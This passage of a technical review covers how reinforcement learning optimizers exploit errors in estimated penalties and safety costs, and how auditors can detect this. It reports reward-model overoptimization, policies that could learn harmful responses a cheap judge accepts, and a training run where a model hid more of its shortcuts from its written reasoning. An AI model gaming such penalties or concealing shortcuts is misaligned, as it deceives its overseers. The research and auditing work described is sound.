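The best penalties were informative about the model's error, but on HalfCheetah they were considerably less reliable for policies that had exploited the model. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers need better penalties for the errors that training produces.

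Another test was whether the penalties could identify the largest 1% of errors. MOPO's penalty was higher for one of these errors than for an ordinary case about 92% of the time. But its average precision was only 0.20, where a perfect detector would score 1 and a random one about 0.01. A threshold on this penalty would therefore miss many of the worst errors or raise many false alarms.

Even a high correlation would not show that MOPO's assumption holds. In the route example, u could rank a thousand routes perfectly and still be far too low for C. If u were instead always half the true error, the correlation would be perfect and doubling λ would correct the underestimate.

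Another limitation of the experiment is that the exploitative policies were trained without a penalty. Their training led them to exploit errors in the model, but not specifically the errors that the penalty missed. Training with the penalty would favor states where the model is too optimistic and u is low, so the correlation could be worse in the states those policies visit. Testing this would require the same replay for policies trained with the penalty, at several stages of training.

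### How shared targets can turn pessimism into optimism

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to measure how much an ensemble of value networks disagrees. Many methods subtract this disagreement from the training target, which all the networks share. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that this can raise the value of an uncertain action.

Pessimism can raise an action's estimated value, because lowering a network's targets in one place can raise its predictions elsewhere. Suppose the value function is a straight line, the data determine its height at positions 0 and 1, and the policy's action lies at position 2. The height at position 2 is then twice the height at 1 minus the height at 0. If pessimism lowers the target by 3 at position 0 and by 1 at position 1, the height at position 2 changes by −2 + 3 = +1. The final estimate also subtracts the networks' disagreement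 at position 2, but networks trained on identical targets may disagree very little there. If they disagree by less than 1, the action's estimated value still rises.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derived a formula for this effect in infinitely wide networks. They also simulated 1,000 small random problems, each with linear value functions and 25 recorded steps. In 221 of the problems, at least one action received a bonus instead of a penalty.

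The remedy, a method called MSG, gives each network its own target, based only on that network's estimates, and subtracts the disagreement between networks at the end. The disagreement is measured as a standard deviation, which cannot be negative, so subtracting it can never add a bonus. In the tests, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze by combining parts of recorded paths. With 64 networks, MSG scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two datasets for the largest maze, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method listed in the paper. The versions with shared targets failed completely, although they differed from MSG by only two lines of code.

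We can't tell from these scores whether the shared targets made the values too high or too low. On simpler running and hopping tasks, a shared target based on the lowest of four estimates worked as well as MSG, but with 64 networks it did much worse on seven of the 12 datasets. The lowest of 64 estimates is usually lower than the lowest of four, so too much pessimism could be the cause there.

Independent targets also don't make the uncertainty estimate accurate. In the maze tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the networks' average estimate. If the errors were normally distributed and the standard deviation were correct, the true value would be more than four standard deviations below that average only about once in 30,000 cases. The need for such a large deduction suggests that the networks' disagreement understated their error.

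Networks with the same design and data can also agree on a wrong answer, like the two models with the same built-in bias in the refugee study. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this kind of limit with datasets that contain only expert behavior. They believe an ensemble cannot make accurate predictions about bad actions if the data contain no examples of them, and they added CQL's term to make the values more pessimistic.

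### Noise in the penalty

Some penalties rely on random samples. MOBILE, a 2023 method, draws 10 possible next states from the dynamics model, calculates the target for each and uses the spread of these targets as the penalty. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) argues that the noise from sampling slows training and forces developers to use larger penalties than they would otherwise need.

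The paper proves a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. The limit becomes looser with fewer samples, and it is too loose to be very informative about real tasks. For HalfCheetah, the paper's figure for the largest reward per step is about 11.7, so with γ = 0.99 no policy can have a value above 1,170. With 10 samples and 95% confidence, the limit on the shortfall is about 6,200, even before multiplying by the number of steps and the size of the network's weights.

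The experiments are more informative. They replaced the samples with a calculation that passes a mean and a variance through each layer of the value network. Training converged faster, but final performance was about the same, as one would expect if the samples had added only fresh noise.

The replacement could introduce a persistent error because it ignores correlations between neurons. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal with a standard deviation of 1, and the next neuron adds them. The true standard deviation of the sum is 2, but the calculation gives 1.41. A policy that reached states where this happens often could lower its penalty without lowering the true uncertainty. Akgül and colleagues chose the approximation because tracking the correlations takes much more computation and, in their view, brings too little benefit.

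### Failure with a perfect model

If errors in the dynamics model were the main problem, a better model should produce a better policy. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. With no model error, the penalties in MOPO, MOBILE and similar methods were zero, which made the methods identical.

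Performance collapsed on most of the Hopper and Walker2d tasks (Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot). On five of the nine datasets, scores were 84% to 96% lower than MOBILE's scores with a learned model. On one Walker2d dataset, the score fell from 115.2 to 7.7. HalfCheetah scores changed much less, ranging from a 1% gain to a 22% loss.

Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to the short length of the simulations. These methods start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps, often between one and five, to keep model errors from accumulating. Some states can therefore appear only on the last step of a simulation. For example, suppose the data cover positions 0 to 5 in a corridor, a robot moves at most one position per step, and each simulation has three steps. The robot can then reach position 8 only on the last step.

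Position 8 therefore appears in the training data as a next state, but the policy never acts there. The target for moving from 7 to 8 uses the value of position 8, and no update corrects that value. If the network estimates it at 500, the value of moving from 7 to 8 becomes about 495, and the error spreads back to position 5, whose value becomes about 485. The policy learns to move toward position 8, whatever its true value. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states.

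The researchers confirmed the explanation in a simple two-dimensional environment with perfect dynamics. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to favor states and actions it had not observed, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. Supplying the correct values for only these states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, eliminated the problem.

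The overestimation behind the collapse of the unpenalized procedure came from the value function, not from errors in the learned model. In one Walker2d experiment, the estimated values grew beyond 10 billion, which would require rewards of about 100 million per step. On the three datasets checked, the learned model's average rewards were between 2.4 and 4.9, no higher than the true ones.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had worked partly by accident. A dynamics model tends to be less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also likely to be. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among value networks was only 0.27 to 0.49, which is weaker evidence than the collapse itself.

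In the route example, the policy exploited model error that the penalty understated. With perfect dynamics, the penalty was correctly zero, and the policy instead exploited an error in the value function, which the penalty was not designed to measure. Good performance with a penalty therefore doesn't show that the penalty works for the reason its designers gave.

Edge-of-reach states may also explain part of an earlier result. Lu and colleagues raised the score on the Hopper dataset with expert behavior from 24.9 to 105.8 by using a much heavier penalty and 43-step simulations. They credit the heavier penalty with making long simulations safe. But longer simulations also leave fewer states that the policy can reach only on the last step. Because they changed both settings together, the result doesn't separate the two explanations.

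Sims and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVL, which drops the dynamics penalty and uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value networks, usually 10. This resembles the pessimistic imitator, which uses the lowest probability among plausible programs. With perfect dynamics and one setting retuned, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets, but this test did not include mazes. RAVL also gives every network the same target, the design that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticize.

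Sims and colleagues point out that the dynamics models for these benchmarks are also unusually accurate. Model errors could matter more elsewhere, and in their experiments with camera images, RAVL worked better with a dynamics penalty.

### Too much pessimism

A safeguard can also overestimate the uncertainty and keep the policy from using good actions. Pessimism causes harm when it lowers the value of a good action more than that of a worse one, as it did with route D when λ was 2. If every value were 43 too low, the policy would still make the same choices.

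CQL's design partly addresses this. An earlier form of its loss lowers the estimated values of the policy's actions without raising those of the recorded actions, which gives a lower bound on the value of every action. The later form also raises the estimates for recorded actions, and it bounds only the policy's average value. On the three Hopper datasets, the earlier form's estimates were 151, 23 and 157 below the true values, compared with 43, 11 and 7 for the later form.

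The amount of pessimism that works best depends on the task and the data. When Ghasemipour and colleagues varied the strength of CQL's term in the maze tasks, omitting it worked better than making it too strong, except with a single network. One of their best results in the largest mazes didn't use the term. The maze datasets contain varied paths that the policy has to combine, so a strong preference for recorded actions can prevent useful combinations. The term was necessary on datasets with only expert behavior.

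Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings for each of 12 benchmark datasets. The search chose the ensemble's standard deviation as the penalty for six of them, and the best penalty weight λ for those six ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. A single λ would therefore be far too weak for some tasks or far too strong for others. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2.

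Tuning λ is difficult in a real offline problem. The obvious way to compare two settings of λ is to run both resulting policies in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. If the developer compares the policies' estimated values instead, a penalty that is too weak can look better because it corrects less of the overestimation.

Lu and colleagues also tried adjusting λ automatically during training to bring the penalty to a set level. With the same settings for every dataset, this version averaged 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with settings tuned for each dataset. It is more realistic, but it has the same weakness as the adjustable λ in constrained training. If the policy moves to states where u is too low, the measured penalty falls, and the procedure reduces λ.

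## Do learned safety costs understate danger where the policy goes?

Constrained reinforcement learning has the same problem, but here λ is adjustable and weights a predicted safety cost. The designer sets a cost budget d for each episode (one complete attempt at a task), such as 25 steps spent in a hazard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these methods usually learn two value functions, a reward critic that predicts future reward and a cost critic that predicts future cost. Training favors actions with a high value of predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost. The weight λ, also called the Lagrange multiplier, rises when the cost is over budget.

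In robot simulations, the simulator gives the true cost of every step, so only the forecast of later costs can be wrong. With language models, the cost of a finished response usually comes from a learned model too.

### How a low forecast switches off the penalty

Some methods adjust λ using the cost critic's forecast. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this rule to building control, where the constraint limits discomfort.

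Suppose the budget is 25, the policy's true cost is 40, and the critic predicts 20. Each update changes λ by 0.1 × (cost − 25)/25. With the true cost, λ would rise by 0.06 per update, from 1 to 4 over 50 updates. With the critic's prediction, it falls by 0.02 per update and reaches zero after 50. The policy then trains on reward alone, although its true cost is 60% over budget.

If the critic always predicts half the true cost, λ begins to rise again when the true cost passes 50, and training settles at a true cost of about twice the budget. If the critic's underestimate grows as the policy changes, λ may never rise again.

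Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in reward estimates matter less than errors in cost estimates, because reward estimates only need to rank the actions correctly. Adding 10 to every reward estimate doesn't change any choice. But training compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit to adjust λ, so subtracting 10 from every cost estimate can make λ fall when it should rise.

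### Evidence that cost critics predict too little

A cost critic tends to underestimate cost for the same reason that a reward critic tends to overestimate reward. When λ is above zero, training favors actions with low predicted costs, including some whose costs are underestimated, and the error then spreads to the predictions for earlier steps.

Wu and colleagues measured this error in SAC-Lag, a common method that reuses old data. At several points in training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average cost with the critic's forecast. In both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy often exceeded the cost limit.

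Methods that learn from fresh data, rather than reusing old data, can also underestimate costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested two such methods. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ using the current violation, its running total and its trend. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), from 2017, limits how far each update can move the policy. In several environments, both methods' cost forecasts were consistently lower than the true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes.

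Gao and colleagues conclude that underestimation is a key cause of constraint violations. The comparison alone does not establish this, because the violations could also cause the underestimation. If a policy becomes riskier faster than its critic learns, the critic will underestimate the true cost.

### Updating λ from measured costs

A simple remedy is to adjust λ using the costs of completed episodes. In the example above, λ would then rise to 4 instead of falling to zero. But the policy still chooses its actions using the critic's forecasts, which λ only multiplies.

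Suppose a robot has a safe route with a reward of 5 and a cost of 10, and a risky route with a reward of 8 and a cost of 60. The critic predicts the safe route's cost correctly. If it predicts a cost of 20 for the risky route, the safe route scores higher once λ passes 0.3, and the measured costs will raise λ that far. If it predicts 5, the risky route scores higher at every λ. The measured costs then raise λ to its upper limit, and each increase widens the gap between the scores. Adjusting λ from measured costs can therefore make up for an underestimate of the danger only if the critic still ranks the routes correctly, or if it also learns from the robot's experience on the risky route.

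Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) report an extreme case in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*. They used a version of SAC-Lagrangian that updates λ from measured costs, and found that the cost critic diverged when its predictions could go below zero. The predicted cost fell to about −800, although possible values range from 0 to 100, and the reward collapsed. At λ = 0.1, a predicted cost of −800 adds 80 to the policy's objective, so the penalty becomes a bonus, much as it does with a negative KL estimate. This fits all three marks of exploitation, although Simsir and colleagues mention it only briefly, to explain why they floor the critic's predictions at zero. The floor removes the bonus, but the critic can still predict zero cost for a dangerous action.

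Their own method also updates λ from measured costs, and they prove a limit on the average cost during training. Each update adds η × (measured cost − d)/d to λ, where η is the step size. If the cost stayed over budget, these additions would accumulate until λ reached its upper limit. As long as λ has not reached that limit, the average measured cost over N updates is therefore at most

d + d × (upper limit of λ − starting value of λ) / (η × N)

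This guarantee holds no matter how bad the critic is, but it can take a long time to become useful. In three of their four navigation tasks, the budget is 25, λ starts at 0 and cannot exceed 10, and η is 0.005. Training lasts 3 million steps, or about 3,000 full episodes. Even with one update per episode, the guarantee allows an average cost of about 42.

The guarantee also covers only the average cost over training. A policy that alternated between costs of 0 and 50 would meet a budget of 25 on average but exceed it half the time. The guarantee no longer applies if λ reaches its upper limit, as it does in the example with the misranked routes.

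Simsir and colleagues also replace the usual cost forecast with a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how likely the next violation is and how soon it would come. With their discount factor of 0.9, a violation that is sure to happen in 10 steps counts as 0.35. On one car navigation task, using an ordinary cost critic instead gave lower rewards and more violations. The new forecast can also be biased, because it learns partly from the behavior of older policies.

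### Errors from approximating the constraint

A policy can exceed its budget even if the critic is exactly right about the current policy, because checking an update requires the cost of a policy the method has not yet run. Gao and colleagues explain that CPO estimates this cost from the states the old policy visited and treats the cost as linear in the model's parameters.

For example, let x be the size of the update, and suppose the true cost is 20 + 10x + 20x². CPO uses only the current cost of 20 and the slope of 10, so with a budget of 25 it allows an update of 0.5. The new policy's true cost is 30. The next round of data reveals the violation, and CPO then takes a step to reduce the cost, so this error does not persist as a critic's error can. The optimizer can still gain from the error at each step, because larger updates usually bring more reward and a larger error.

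CPO contains this error by limiting the KL divergence between successive policies to a small number φ. In theory, the cost can then exceed the budget by at most

√(2φ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. The quantity ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's actions are expected to cost more or less than the old policy's. With the settings that Gao and colleagues used (φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99), the limit is 1,400 × ε. If ε is only 0.1, the cost could exceed the budget by 140. When each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot be more than 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing. CPO's safety in practice therefore depends on how its updates behave, and the theorem says little about that.

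### Overestimating the cost on purpose

If errors in one direction are more dangerous, a designer can bias the prediction in the other direction. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) does this by reversing the sign of the extra term in conservative Q-learning (CQL). Its critic predicts the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. The reversed term raises this prediction for actions the policy favors and lowers it for actions in the recorded data.

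In the earlier CQL example, the data contain action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the policy chooses each half the time. With α = 0.05, the reversed term adds 0.20 to B's predicted failure probability and subtracts 0.02 from A's. This raises the average prediction over the policy's choices by 0.09. The theoretical limit on failures relies on this average, but the prediction for an individual action can still be too low.

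This matters because the method also uses the critic to screen individual actions. Before each step, it samples up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest predicted failure probability. Choosing the lowest estimate exposes the method to the optimizer's curse, but similar actions probably have similar errors, which weakens the effect.

In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. A related method that used an ensemble of critics also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training. The policy learned the task more slowly when the researchers set a stricter limit on failures. Some failures occurred even when the limit was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to the critic's errors early in training, before it had seen enough failures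 to predict them.

### Upper bounds from several critics

Wu and colleagues instead train several cost critics and use their average forecast plus k standard deviations. If four critics predict 18, 22, 26 and 30, the average is 24, which is within a budget of 25. With k = 0.5, the forecast becomes 26.2, which is over budget, so λ rises. With k = 2, the forecast becomes 32.9. If all four critics wrongly predict 20, the forecast stays at 20 for any k. Shared errors like this also affect ensembles in offline learning.

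The upper bound mostly worked in their tests. With k = 0, violations were much more common, and on two tasks the policy never learned to stay within the limit. Larger values of k generally reduced the cost, but too large a value limited the reward. In one of the navigation tasks, even the upper bound did not overestimate the cost early in training. Wu and colleagues explain that costs were rare there and therefore hard to learn. An ensemble can thus give the least protection when its training data contain few examples of danger.

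An added term is meant to reduce the loss of reward by keeping the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit. The policy then collects more data near its current behavior, so the critics' estimates differ less and the safety margin shrinks without any change to k.

They also tested the method on an advertising platform, where a bidding policy had to meet each advertiser's target return. The policy could change only once a week, so a mistake would last a week. In the fourth week, the method still broke the constraint in 17.3% of cases, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. Advertisers paid more than twice as much as under the next best method, so the lower violation rate did not come from giving up reward. However, the test did not include a version without the upper bound.

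### Cost estimates from a fixed dataset

In offline learning, the policy cannot run new episodes to measure costs that would correct λ or the critic. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of upper bound to decide what to optimize. Training optimizes reward when the bound is well below the budget, reduces cost when it is well above, and combines the two goals in between. The method also trains the cost critics to overestimate the cost of the policy's actions, and keeps the policy close to a model of the behavior in the dataset.

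The table compares their method with two others on four simulated robots that must obey a speed limit. Each cell gives the reward, scaled to the range in the dataset, followed by the cost as a multiple of the budget, so a cost below 1 is safe. BCQ-Lagrangian combines imitation with an adjustable λ, and CPQ uses a strongly pessimistic cost critic.

| Robot | Guo and colleagues | BCQ-Lagrangian | CPQ |
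|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 (cost 0.89) | 0.99 (cost 8.40) | −1.01 (cost 0.00) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 (cost 0.00) | 1.06 (cost 63.94) | 0.71 (cost 14.7) |
| Hopper | 0.68 (cost 0.79) | 0.81 (cost 14.92) | 0.57 (cost 0.00) |
| Walker2d | 0.74 (cost 0.30) | 0.80 (cost 0.07) | 0.08 (cost 0.96) |

Guo and colleagues' method was the only one of the three to stay within budget on every robot. Its reward was 0.06 to 0.20 lower than BCQ-Lagrangian's, but on three of the robots BCQ-Lagrangian earned its reward by going far over budget. The clearest loss was on Walker2d, where BCQ-Lagrangian also stayed within budget and earned 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the new method. On HalfCheetah, the new method used none of its budget, so it may have been more cautious than necessary.

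CPQ shows how much pessimism can reduce reward. It was safe on Ant and Walker2d, but its reward was almost zero on Walker2d and lower than that of the worst recorded episode on Ant. It also far exceeded the safety limit on HalfCheetah, so a pessimistic critic does not ensure safety.

These results do not isolate the effect of the upper bound. The method changes several things at once, and the ablations vary the budget and the strength of the pull toward recorded behavior but never remove the bound.

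### Adding cost near past violations

Raising every forecast makes the policy cautious everywhere. MICE, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, raises forecasts mainly in states that resemble those where the policy recently incurred a cost. It stores these states in a memory and compares each new state with the 10 most similar ones. A distance of l counts as a similarity of 0.001/(l² + 0.001), and the extra cost is the square root of the total similarity. Ten exact matches give an extra cost of 3.16, ten states at a distance of 0.1 give 0.95, and ten at a distance of 1 give 0.10. (The method then rescales these numbers.)

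MICE raises the weight on the extra cost when the critic's forecast is below the costs measured in sampled episodes and lowers it when the forecast is above them, so the measured costs correct the critic itself. The formula also multiplies the weight by γ^n at update n. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.007 at the 500th update and 0.00004 at the 1,000th. This makes the extra cost disappear in the proof that the forecasts converge to the right values, but it would also remove the correction if the critic's forecasts were still too low by then. The proof also assumes that a table stores every value and that training visits every state and action infinitely often.

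Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits, using 10 million training steps and six runs per method. They reported the results in graphs, without a table of scores. MICE forecast costs much more accurately than CPO and PID Lagrangian did, and it violated the limits less often. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its rewards were generally similar to or higher than those of the other methods. CPO earned more on a car navigation task and PID Lagrangian earned more on HalfCheetah, but both exceeded the cost limit there, so the extra reward came from behavior that the constraint was meant to prevent.

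Fewer violations alone would not prove that underestimation was the cause, because MICE's extra cost also makes the constraint stricter, which would reduce violations even if the original critic had been accurate. To test this, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. This reduced the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3, so a stricter constraint alone doesn't explain MICE's results.

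They also tried using the higher of two critics' forecasts. This reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, and MICE still produced better compliance. Together, these experiments make it likely that low forecasts contribute to violations, and that it matters where a method raises the forecasts.

### When a language model's cost is also learned

In Safe RLHF, the 2023 method described earlier, developers can sample as many new responses as they like, but the learned cost model also scores those. Its mistakes therefore enter the measured cost, and λ is adjusted using the wrong number. Updating λ from measured costs partly works for robots, but here it also needs a judgment of harm separate from the cost model.

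*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compares the Safe RLHF cost model with expert judgments and finds large disagreements. The cost model scored two examples that experts labeled safe at 0.80 and 0.70, which count as unsafe. A new cost model scored them at 0.05 and 0.35, which count as safe. According to the paper, the original model penalizes certain words regardless of how a response uses them.

The paper attributes part of the problem to training with comparisons, because the model has to assign a higher cost to one of two responses even if both are harmless. This isn't necessarily an error, since both costs could still be on the safe side of the threshold. In Safe RLHF, separate safety labels are supposed to set that threshold, but the two examples show that it can be in the wrong place despite the labels.

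These errors overstate harm, so they would make a language model too cautious rather than dangerous. They also concern fixed pairs of prompts and responses. A cost model could overstate harm on ordinary text but understate it on the responses that training favors. This is a particular concern because the best solutions often lie at the boundary of the constraint, where understated costs are most harmful.

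Constraints can also limit how far training pursues a learned score. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) combines several reward models, each a useful guide only up to a certain score, and uses Lagrange multipliers to keep each score from exceeding that limit. This leaves less room for exploitation, but developers need a more trustworthy evaluation to find the limits. Each model's limit also depends on which other reward models are in use, so it may not carry over to a new combination.

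A penalty may also reduce the visible signs of a problem more than the problem itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

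*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tests more directly whether training shifts harmful responses toward those a safety judge misclassifies. The judge, a commercial model called Jev, supplied the reward for two language models rather than a cost constraint. The paper considers a common arrangement in which a cheap judge makes most of the decisions and a stronger judge checks only the uncertain ones. If the policy learns to produce harmful responses that the cheap judge confidently accepts, those responses never reach the stronger judge.

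The test separates the share of harmful responses that the judge accepts from the number it accepts. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful responses per 1,000 before training, and the judge accepts 20 of them. After training, the model gives 10 per 1,000, and the judge accepts 5. The number accepted has fallen from 20 to 5, even though the share has risen from 20% to 50%. The share can rise simply because training removes the kinds of harm that the judge detects, so a rise that looks like exploitation may not be.

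Accepted harm clearly fell in seven of the 11 runs. The change in the other four was too uncertain to classify, and those runs were tested further. None showed a clear increase at this stage. These results are encouraging for that judge and those two models, but a constraint could behave differently. Training always favors a safer score when the judge's score is the reward, but under a constraint that pressure weakens once the estimated cost is within budget, and the policy can use the rest of the budget to increase other rewards.

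## How can one test whether an optimizer is exploiting an estimator?

A training log records the estimated penalty but not the true one, so an auditor cannot detect exploitation from the log alone. The auditor has to check whether the estimation gap is positive, whether it grows with optimization pressure, and whether that growth improves the training objective. Some tests take minutes and catch obvious mistakes in the code, while others need extra training runs or new human labels.

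### Train on the penalty alone

A quick test of the real system is to remove the reward and train the policy only to minimize the estimated penalty. With a KL penalty, the policy should end up matching the reference, where KL has its minimum of zero. If the average estimate stays below zero by more than chance would produce, the estimator is faulty. For example, if the standard error of the average is 0.5 nats, an estimate of −0.5 means little, but −3 is almost certainly not noise.

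It helps to test the policy from two starting points. A policy that starts at the reference should stay there, apart from small random movements. If the minimum-length fault described earlier were present and k1 were in the loss, the policy would instead make the end token more probable while the estimated KL fell below zero. A policy that starts far from the reference should return to it. In Tang and Munos's version of this second test, k1 in the loss failed because the true KL rose.

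The test also works for safety costs with a known minimum, as with the critic that predicted a cost of −800 when no cost could be below zero. For diffusion models, it could help explain the negative KL estimates that Ou and colleagues found. If the estimate still falls below zero without a reward, the reward is not the cause.

The test takes one short training run and needs no reward model, but passing it is much weaker evidence than failing it. When k3 is used in the loss, it passes despite its wrong gradient, because it can't go negative and both directions of KL are lowest at the reference. An estimator that always returns half the true KL also passes. Without a reward, the policy has no reason to produce the strange, high-scoring outputs on which a learned cost model may be least reliable, so the test can miss errors there.

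### Compare with an exact answer

On a small enough problem, an auditor can sum over every possible output to get the true penalty and its gradient, then compare them with what the training code produces. Tang and Munos did this with 100 possible answers, and Shah and colleagues did it with short binary sequences.

Repeating the comparison with larger samples separates noise from bias, because only noise shrinks. For example, if a policy answers A 90% of the time, the reference is 50/50, and the loss uses k3, the correct gradient is 2.2 but k3's gradient averages 4.4. With four samples, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5.9 and hides the difference. With 10,000 samples, it falls to about 0.12, and the remaining error of 2.2 is clearly bias. Tang and Munos also calculated the best policy under each direction of KL and measured how far the trained policy was from both, which showed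 what training was optimizing.

The test problem should have outputs of at least two tokens, since a gradient that is right for each token can still be wrong for the whole response. The test should run the same code as the real system, because a clean rewrite may not contain the fault. A small problem won't reproduce differences between inference engines or a learned model's mistakes on unfamiliar text, but the test is still worth running because it takes only minutes on an ordinary computer.

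### Measure the penalty independently

The most direct test is to save checkpoints during training, generate new responses from each one, and score them with an estimator that training never used. The auditor can then subtract the training estimate from the independent one to estimate the gap between the true value and the training estimate, and plot that gap against training steps.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which studies the same kind of gap for rewards, suggests also reporting the gap minus its starting value. This distinguishes an error present from the start from one that optimization has made worse. The paper adds that the two scores should still be reported alongside the gap. The gap can widen because the independent score gets worse or because the training score gets better, and these are different problems.

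Amini and colleagues provide a good independent estimator for KL. The plain estimator, k1, uses only the probabilities of the token the policy chose at each position. But the policy and the reference model both assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the software can calculate the exact KL between their next-token distributions. Amini and colleagues add up these exact values along each sampled response. This is an application of Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known, in this case the text so far.

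For the 90/10 policy and 50/50 reference, k1 gives either +0.59 or −1.61, while the Rao–Blackwellized estimator gives the true value of 0.37 every time. On longer responses, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator is still somewhat noisy because it depends on which earlier tokens were sampled. If two models differ only after the opening token Y, with a KL of 2 nats there, it gives 2 for responses that start with Y and 0 for the rest.

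The estimator is never negative, has the same expected value as k1, and has no more variance. Amini and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. Both estimators gave an average KL of 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for k1 and 0.11 for the new estimator. With ten, it fell to 0.05 for k1 and 0.03 for the new estimator. k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It is unbiased in theory, but a few responses that were far more probable under the reference model than under the trained model made it numerically unstable.

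The estimator adds little computing time because the model already calculates all the next-token probabilities to generate text. Memory may be a bigger concern, because a 1,000-token response with a vocabulary of 100,000 involves 100 million probabilities for each model. However, the software can process them a few positions at a time.

It also exposes the sampling faults that can make measured KL negative. In the earlier top-k example, k1 gives −0.81 and the new estimator gives the policy's true KL of +0.75. But if top-k sampling also generates the audit's text, the estimate leaves out what the policy would write after a rare token. The auditor should therefore turn off top-k sampling, as Hugging Face advises for training.

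Safety costs need a different independent measure. For a robot, the auditor can run the policy and count the real costs. For a language model, people can label the responses, or a program can check them if the task allows it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) executes every output and logs its true reward, even in runs that train on something else. The paper also tested a statistic meant to track the gap between the true reward and the reward used in training, but in one training run its rank correlation with the gap was only 0.06.

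Single-number summaries can mislead in other ways. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes two such summaries for rewards. The first is the correlation between the training score and the true score over a recent window of steps. If an estimated penalty is always half the true one, this correlation is 1 even as the gap between the two penalties grows. If the policy has stopped changing and only independent noise remains, the correlation is near zero although nothing is wrong. The second summary compares how much the two scores grow after rescaling them to match during the first 10% of training. With the half-sized penalty, the rescaling removes the error, so the summary stays at zero. Plotting both scores in their original units avoids these problems.

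### How many samples an audit needs

Suppose the log-ratios of whole responses have a standard deviation of 5 nats. The average log-ratio of 100 responses then has a standard error of 5/√100 = 0.5 nats, so a measured gap of 1 nat is two standard errors from zero. The table shows an invented audit with 100 new responses at each checkpoint and β = 0.1. The training log averages so many responses that its noise is negligible.

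| Step | Reward | KL in training log | Independent KL | Gap | Training objective | Intended objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 1.70 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 2.10 | 4.2 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 1.68 | 1.29 |

The gap is less than one standard error at step 500, so it could be noise, but it is almost eight standard errors at step 2,000. It grew by 3.5 nats between those steps. Because that growth is the difference between two noisy measurements, its standard error is larger, at 0.5 × √2, or 0.71 nats. The growth is therefore about five standard errors.

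The last two columns show that the training objective rose by 0.08 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, while the intended objective fell by 0.15. If the gap had stayed at 1.6, the training objective would have fallen to 1.45. It therefore rose only because the gap widened, and the run has all three marks of exploitation.

With 100 responses, the audit would detect a true gap of 1 nat only about half the time. A measured gap of 1 nat just reaches the two-standard-error threshold, and the measurement is as likely to fall below 1 as above it. About 200 responses would raise the chance of detection to 80%. Using the Rao–Blackwellized estimator would help about as much, since it roughly halved the variance in Amini and colleagues' test.

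These calculations fail if rare responses contribute most of the KL. Suppose one response in 1,000 is long nonsense with a log-ratio of 2,000 nats. Such responses add 2 nats to the true KL, but a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and then nothing in the sample would reveal the problem. It's therefore worth searching the training samples for extreme cases as well as averaging over new samples.

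Measuring a harm rate accurately takes a large sample of human labels. If 4% of responses are harmful, the standard error with 100 labels is 2 percentage points, too large to distinguish 4% from an estimated 2%. With 1,000 labels, it is 0.6 points. Generating responses costs little compared with training, so human labeling will usually be the main expense of the test.

### Change the optimization pressure

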